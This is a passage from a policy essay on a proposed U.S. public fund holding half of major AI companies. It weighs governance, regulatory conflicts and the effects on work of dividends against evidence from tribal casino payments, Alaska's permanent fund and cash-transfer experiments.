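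The Bureau of Indian Affairs must reject a tribe's plan for casino payments if it breaks federal civil rights law for tribes or limits payments to certain members without a reasonable justification (CustomsMobile). The tribe must also provide a court or other forum for disputes about payments (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010). But the bureau leaves disputes over membership to the tribes, so the process offers little protection against disenrollment.

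Federal oversight of tribal casino payments is weakest after the Bureau of Indian Affairs approves a tribe's payment plan. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General (2003) found that nobody monitored whether tribes followed their plans. The bureau had no power to enforce the plans it approved. The National Indian Gaming Commission could fine a tribe for improper payments but had no system for finding them.

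The inspector general had also recommended requiring tribes to provide more financial information. The bureau concluded that it could not force them to. In a 2012 follow-up, the inspector general agreed that no law or regulation expressly gave the bureau that power, but pointed out that the bureau could have refused to approve plans until the tribes cooperated, according to Turtle Talk's *Interior Office of Inspector General Follow-Up to 2003 Report* (2012).

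An AI fund could borrow the idea of a fixed split between payments and public services, but it would also need published accounts and a yearly outside audit. A promise to spend 60 percent on services is hard to check if nobody outside the government knows how much money there was.

### Alaska's trustees

The governor appoints all six trustees of the corporation that invests Alaska's permanent fund, and legislators do not confirm them. Two are cabinet members, one of whom is the revenue commissioner. The other four are members of the public who serve staggered four-year terms. A new governor can therefore choose three trustees within about a year and a majority within two years.

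The constitution allows the trustees to put the principal only into income-producing investments that state law permits. The law once listed the permitted types, but it now requires the trustees to diversify and invest as a prudent institution would. From its start through the end of 2025, the fund earned $114.5 billion and paid out $51.4 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. The $63.1 billion it kept includes $8.3 billion that legislators added to the principal by special appropriation, beyond the money they transferred to offset inflation. Those extra deposits are consistent with voters wanting to protect the fund, although years of high oil prices also made saving easier.

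Politics has still affected the corporation. In December 2021 the trustees voted five to one to fire its chief executive, Angela Rodell, after a year of record returns. She had warned against withdrawing more than the fund could sustain, while Governor Dunleavy wanted a larger withdrawal to help pay for dividends. Rodell called the firing political retribution. Dunleavy denied any part in it, and investigators hired by legislators found no proof that he had ordered it. In 2024, leaked emails showed staff complaining that a trustee had pushed them to meet the trustee's business contacts.

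These disputes matter, but the Alaska fund's structure limits the damage any one trustee can do. Its money is spread across thousands of investments, and it rarely owns enough of a company to tell the executives what to do. The managers of the proposed AI fund, by contrast, would have half the votes in some of the most important companies in the world.

### The seven commissioners

The Sanders bill would give those votes to a new body inside the Treasury Department, the Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members, subject to Senate confirmation, choosing four from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and three from lists supplied by the speaker of the House.

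No more than four commissioners could belong to the same party. But the minority leaders would not supply any of the lists, so a party that controlled both chambers could pick independents or friendly members of the other party for the remaining seats.

Commissioners would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. That protection might not survive in court, since the Supreme Court struck down a similar one for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. The bill does not stagger the first terms, so all seven commissioners could leave office at about the same time.

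The bill's rules on conflicts of interest are strict. Commissioners would have to sell any shares in the AI companies, could not have worked for one in the previous two years, and could not take a job with one for five years after leaving office. But it reserves only one of the seven seats for someone with experience managing a large public or institutional fund.

The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among the AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The U.S. Senate text does not rank these goals or include a large dividend among them. Suppose a company could save $1 billion a year by replacing 10,000 employees with AI. The commission would have reason to oppose the plan for the workers' sake, even though half of the savings would belong to the public.

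The commission would also put as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. Shareholders can normally sue directors who knowingly sacrifice the company's interests to some other cause, but the bill would protect the fund's directors from such lawsuits when they pursued the five goals. This protection would let them act on the goals in practice. Private investors would probably pay less for their half of the shares, because the fund's directors could legally act against their financial interests.

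With half the votes, the commission would usually get its way, even though it would be just short of a majority. Nearly all the other shareholders would have to vote against the commission to stop it, and many small shareholders never vote.

Its power over safety is less certain because the bill forbids it to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. If the commissioners thought a new kind of AI model was too dangerous to release and blocked it at only one company, rivals could take that company's customers. Blocking it at all five leading companies might break the ban on coordination. Congress could order every company to wait, but it doesn't need to own shares to do that.

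The bill requires the commission to publish its shareholder votes every quarter. It also requires a yearly report on the actions of "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars commissioners from serving on those boards. This looks like a drafting mistake. Unless Congress corrected it, the report would not have to cover the directors who represented the public.

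### When the regulator is also the owner

The federal government makes the rules on AI safety, privacy, copyright and competition. If it also owned half of each AI company, some of those rules would cost it money. Suppose a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10 percent. A $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and its yearly payout would fall by $35 billion, or about $103 per person. That may be worth paying to prevent a disaster, but voters would see their checks shrink without seeing the disaster that the rule prevented.

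Tribes faced the same conflict in 2020. They owned the casinos, decided when health risks required closing them and, in many cases, shared the profits with the people who elected their leaders. The tribes that paid members a share of the profits closed their casinos for less time, which is some of the most relevant evidence that a dividend could weaken safety rules. The pressure on Congress might be milder, because $103 a year is much less than some tribal members stood to lose, but it would grow if AI dividends became a large part of people's income.

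The government might also favor the companies it partly owned. It would own half of every company above the $200 million threshold and nothing in the startups below it. A licensing rule that only large companies could afford to follow might protect the public's investment by keeping new competitors out. The commission's duty to promote competition would not help much, since it covers only companies already above the threshold.

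The problem can be overstated. The government already gains when banks and drug companies prosper, because it taxes their profits, yet it still regulates them. An owner that represents the public may also have more reason to be careful than a private one. If an AI system shut down hospitals, the company's shareholders might lose their investment, but the public would bear most of the harm.

Wilkins and Tucker think public stakes could give people a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. They criticize the Trump administration for acquiring its stakes with almost no public discussion. Their case for public ownership depends on voters using that say to pursue more than their dividends, and the casino evidence on this is discouraging.

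### Owning shares without running the companies

The fund could hold its shares passively, either by not voting or by copying the way other shareholders vote. This would prevent officials from ordering a company to build a data center in a friendly senator's state. But the existing shareholders would keep control. A founder whose stake fell from 30 percent to 15 percent when the fund got its shares would still effectively control 30 percent of the vote. The public would have no power to block a reckless decision. A later Congress could also tell the fund to start voting.

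Non-voting shares would make it harder for a later government to take control, so companies and investors might accept them more readily. The main disadvantage is that other people would decide when the public got paid. A founder who did not need the cash could reinvest every dollar of profit for decades. To prevent this, the law could require each company to pay out a minimum share of its profits, perhaps 20 percent, and to treat the public's shares as well as everyone else's. A company that was losing money would still pay nothing.

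Neither arrangement removes the conflict over regulation, because the government would still have more to pay out when share prices rose.

Individual ownership would take the votes away from the government altogether. Trammell and Ho rank it above a state fund for the control it gives citizens, but most people would have little use for that control. Someone with $20,600 spread over dozens of companies has no good reason to study hundreds of shareholder proposals when one vote among 340 million will not change the result. Most people would probably let an investment firm vote for them, and a few firms could have as much power as the commission but no duty to the public. The law could reduce this risk by letting people choose who votes their shares, such as a labor union, a safety organization or a manager who seeks only the highest return.

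Individual owners would still be voters, so a safety rule that cut the value of their shares could be just as unpopular. Diversifying the fund would do more to reduce opposition. If AI shares made up only a tenth of the $7 trillion fund, a rule that cut their value by 10 percent would lower each person's payment by about $10 instead of $103. But the fund would first have to sell $6.3 trillion of AI shares, which would take years to do without pushing prices down, and the public would miss part of the gain if AI companies kept growing.

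While the fund still held most of those shares, Congress could at least assign safety rules and fund management to different people. A safety agency with its own budget and no role in the fund would not have to explain a fall in the share price. Congress might still pressure the agency, because members would have to explain smaller checks to voters.

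## Judging whether results from small payments hold for large ones

Most of the evidence on dividends comes from small payments. Alaskans usually get between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, and the Cherokee adults in the North Carolina study got several thousand. Most of these people could also earn a wage. People who lost their work to AI would need a dividend that covered rent and food, and neither program shows how a payment that large would affect them.

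### The fund it would take to replace wages

In the second quarter of 2026, American employers paid workers at a rate of $16.35 trillion a year, including benefits, according to the St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026). A fund that paid out 5 percent a year would need $327 trillion to match that. This is about 47 times the $7 trillion that the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders expects its AI fund to hold, and about ten times the yearly output of the US economy.

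| Share of US pay replaced | Yearly payout | Payment per person | Fund needed | Multiple of $7 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the Sanders fund) | $350 billion | $1,029 | $7 trillion | 1 |
| 10% | $1.6 trillion | $4,809 | $33 trillion | 5 |
| 50% | $8.2 trillion | $24,044 | $163 trillion | 23 |
| 100% | $16.35 trillion | $48,087 | $327 trillion | 47 |

Even the payment in the last row would leave some workers with less than they had earned. A family of four would get about $192,000, but a single person who had earned $100,000 would lose more than half of their income.

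The same problem would appear much sooner if AI eliminated a tenth of all pay. A $33 trillion fund could cover the loss if the government paid only the people who lost their wages. But a dividend goes to everyone, so each person who lost wages would get less than $5,000.

AI companies may become far more valuable. If the fund grew by 20 percent a year and paid out nothing, it would reach $327 trillion in about 21 years. But wages would probably have risen by then, so the target would be higher.

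Owning half of each company also limits what the public can receive. If machines did all the work, and AI companies collected today's entire wage bill as profit and paid it all out, the public would get half, or about $24,000 per person. Profits would have to be twice that large for the public's half to replace all of today's pay. Competition might push prices down and keep profits well below that level, in which case households would gain from cheaper goods instead of a bigger dividend.

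None of this has happened yet. Employee pay fell to 49.6 percent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, and the year is on track to be the first below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Total pay rose by 4.8 percent before inflation in the year to the second quarter, but workers' share is shrinking because profits are growing faster.

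### Experiments with larger payments

The income experiments of the 1970s tested payments closer to a living income. They guaranteed low-income families enough to live on, usually for three to five years, and reduced the payment as the family earned more. Gibson and colleagues report that husbands worked 1 to 9 percent fewer hours than husbands in the comparison groups. The reduction was 3 to 33 percent for wives and 7 to 30 percent for single parents, although few of the differences were statistically significant.

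These programs reduced payments as earnings rose, which gave people more reason to cut their work than a flat dividend would. But a parent who knows the money will stop in three years would be unwise to quit a good job. The experiment in Seattle and Denver enrolled some families for 20 years, which helps show how much the time limit matters. Husbands and second earners in those families did not cut their work any more than their counterparts enrolled for shorter periods, but single parents did.

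The largest recent American trial paid 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. OpenResearch, a nonprofit partly funded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran it in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. The participants were aged 21 to 40, and the payments equaled about 40 percent of their average household income.

According to *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, recipients were less likely to work than the comparison group and worked one to two hours less a week. Their yearly income apart from the payments was about $2,000 lower. After counting the payments, including the $600 a year that each member of the comparison group received, recipients were still about $9,400 a year better off.

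In a companion study of the participants' health, recipients felt less stress and had less trouble affording food in the first year, but these gains faded, and their physical health did not improve. The lasting mental health benefits among the Cherokee participants therefore seem less certain to carry over to larger payments, although those participants grew up with the payments, while the OpenResearch recipients were already adults.

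An experiment that spreads its recipients across two states also cannot show how a community changes when many neighbors get the money. A 1970s experiment in the town of Dauphin in Manitoba, Canada, offers some evidence on this. Anyone in Dauphin whose income fell below a threshold could claim payments, and about 30 percent of residents received them.

Labor force participation fell by 14.7 percent in Dauphin, compared with 11.3 percent among recipients scattered elsewhere. Young and single people accounted for most of the drop. People may have felt less ashamed to take the money, or to work less, when others around them were doing the same. If so, studies of scattered recipients, including the study of Swedish lottery winners used to make the prediction for Alaska, may underestimate how much a national dividend would reduce work.

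Study probably replaced some of the lost work in Dauphin. The share of students who went on to the last years of high school rose from 81 to 99 percent, while it fell from 99 to 90 percent in the comparison area. The estimate of lost work is uncertain because it comes from a small sample that may not represent the town.

### Tribes with very large payments

The Shakopee Mdewakanton Sioux Community owns a large casino near Minneapolis and has only a few hundred members. In 2012 The New York Times reported that each adult received about $84,000 a month, or roughly $1 million a year. The tribe's leader, Stanley Crooks, told the newspaper that unemployment was 99.2 percent and "entirely voluntary."

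If that figure is roughly right, nearly everyone stops doing paid work when they receive enough money. But it comes from a remark in an interview, not a study. It doesn't show how many members worked before the payments became so large, or how many did unpaid work for the tribe or their families. It is also weak evidence about more plausible AI dividends, because $1 million is about 21 times the payment that would replace all American wages. People might react very differently to $20,000 or $48,000.

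Research on many tribes at once should help fill this gap, but it can't separate the effects of large payments from those of small ones. Using tax records, Akee and colleagues found that where a tribe had applied to make payments, employment among American Indians on reservations was 1.8 percentage points lower than the casino alone would explain. Employment among those living off reservations did not clearly change.

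People living away from reservations could collect payments but were less likely to work at the casino, so the result for them suggests that the money alone did not make many of them stop working. However, tribal payments are taxable, so someone who left a job might still appear in the tax records that Akee and colleagues used to measure employment. An average that includes many tribes paying very little could also hide a large reduction in work at a few rich tribes.

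Other evidence is mixed. Gibson and colleagues describe a study of reservations from 1990 to 2000 in which unemployment fell, but the share of Native Americans working or looking for work also fell. In interviews at one tribe, people described young adults living off their payments, but adults in general seemed to work as much as before.

### Iran's payments to nearly everyone

Iran has tried large payments on a national scale. In late 2010 the government sharply raised the price of fuel, which it had been subsidizing, and began paying each person a fixed 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45, to compensate. The payments came to a little over a quarter of the median household's income. The same share would be more than $20,000 a year for an American household earning $80,000.

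Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei studied how the payments affected work, partly by comparing households that began receiving them at different times. According to Gibson and colleagues' summary, low-income men were no less likely to work or look for work in the first year, and low-income women were 7 percent more likely to do so. Self-employed men worked slightly longer hours, which Gibson and colleagues see as a sign that businesses were busier.

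Iran's payments provide some of the best evidence that a fairly large national payment need not cause many people to stop working. But Iranian families also had to pay more for fuel. A family that received $180 a month and spent an extra $100 on fuel would be only $80 better off, so it would have much less reason to cut back on work than if it had kept the full $180.

Comparing early and late recipients also misses any new jobs or higher prices that affected both groups. And one year is a short time for people to decide they can afford to work less.

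Iran is not a good test over a longer period because the payment did not keep its value. Gibson and colleagues report that it was initially enough for subsistence but that inflation eroded it very quickly. At 30 percent inflation, a fixed payment loses half its purchasing power in less than three years. Sanctions, a falling currency and the higher fuel prices all contributed to Iran's inflation, so the payments don't account for all of it.

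Rising prices reduced the payment's value without anyone having to vote for a cut. An AI dividend could avoid this by rising with prices, as long as the fund earned enough to pay for the increases.

### What changes at national scale

A large national payment could raise prices instead of creating jobs. The $350 billion payout under the Sanders bill would equal about 1 percent of annual US output, so businesses could probably meet most of the extra demand if they had spare workers and equipment. A payment of $24,000 per person would equal about a quarter of that output. If people received it on top of their wages, before AI had increased production, they would have much more money to spend on roughly the same supply of goods.

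Dauphin shows how this might begin. Employers there offered about 66 Canadian cents an hour more for new jobs than employers in the comparison areas, perhaps because fewer people wanted the jobs. The true difference could be close to zero, though, and the wages of people who were hired were not clearly higher. Higher pay would help the workers who took those jobs, but employers might raise prices to cover it.

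Higher prices would make the findings on Alaska's steady employment and on Cherokee children less reliable as guides to large payments. In Alaska, the extra spending would pay for fewer new jobs. A Cherokee family that received $3,500 could move to a better apartment while most other families in the region had no more to spend than before. If everyone received the money and nobody built more apartments, landlords could raise rents and the family might be unable to move.

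AI could offset some of this by making goods cheaper. Rents might not rise much if people no longer had to live near their jobs. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. However, cheap, remote land is little help to someone who needs to stay near a hospital or an elderly parent.

The source of the money also differs. Tribal casinos earn much of their profit from visitors, while a national AI dividend would bring new money into the country mainly to the extent that AI companies earned profits abroad. The job gains around tribal casinos are therefore a poor guide to what a national dividend would do. Iran is a closer match, because Iranians paid more for fuel and received cash in return.

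The demand effect could also fail if AI did the new work. If AI did half of it, the boost to Alaskan employment that Jones and Marinescu predict from demand would shrink from 1.0 point to 0.5, and their predicted net drop in employment would grow from 0.7 points to 1.2. If AI did all of it, only the income effect would remain. In either case, the evidence from Alaska that men's employment and restaurant jobs rise after large dividends would be a weaker guide to the effects of payments funded by AI.

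AI may not do the new work. Trammell explains that when there are not enough hands to hold the hammers, hammers become less useful and hands become more valuable. If people are still needed for some important tasks, AI could greatly increase demand for their work and raise wages, so the demand effect might still hold. It would not hold if robots could do those tasks too, because owners could keep adding robots and nearly all income would go to those owners.

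A fall in work would also matter less in the second case, because machines could still produce the goods. A more important question would be how people live without jobs they wanted to keep. The Cherokee payments improved family life without changing parents' employment, so we can learn little from them about families who receive money after losing a job. Parents without work might have more time for their children, or they might become depressed and argue more.

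Multiplying the Alaskan estimates would not solve these problems. The earlier prediction of a 0.8-point fall in employment from a $1,029 dividend would grow to about 16 points at $20,000. But someone who might turn down a weekend shift if given an extra $1,000 might be able to leave their job if given $20,000. The true effect could be much larger or smaller than 16 points.

### Whether the payments would last

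Alaskans and tribal members can vote for the governments that pay them, and many do work that employers need. Some people fear that large AI dividends would be less secure because recipients could still vote, but employers would no longer need their work.

Trammell and Ho describe a historical argument for this fear. Industrialization made it worthwhile to educate workers and brought many of them together in cities, where they could organize strikes. This may be partly why workers won the vote and governments began to support people in need. That support might not last if machines did the work.

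Ownership could also become very concentrated. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 percent owned no stock in 2022, according to Trammell. Wealthy people tend to save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small investors. In a fully automated economy, wages would no longer limit the gap between their wealth and everyone else's, so it could keep growing. A small group might then pay for the dividend and have enough money to campaign against it.

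Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. They point to the support that rich countries already give many people who do not work, and they argue that the wealthy can keep one another paying. A rich person who stops paying taxes today faces courts and police funded by other taxpayers. As long as most owners keep supporting that system, no single owner can easily avoid paying, even if recipients could not go on strike.

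The comparison with existing benefits is only partly reassuring. Most workers expect to retire, so they have a personal reason to protect pensions, but the owners of an automated economy might never expect to need a dividend. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that if an arrangement depended on the wealthy continuing to cooperate, a shock or a new bargain among them could upset it.

The Shakopee payments show that people can receive a very large income without working much. Most members reportedly do not work, but they own the casino and elect the leaders who run it. This supports giving people ownership as well as a promise of payments. But the tribe depends on customers who earn money elsewhere and on a legal system that respects its property. A country living on AI dividends would have to preserve both itself.

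Useful labor has not been enough to protect people's payments. Alaskans could work and vote, but legislators still cut their dividend far below the amount set by the formula. Ontario ended a basic income trial early after a change of government. Losing bargaining power would add to this existing political risk, so it makes sense to set up ownership rights and legal protections while workers still earn about half of national income and employers still need them.
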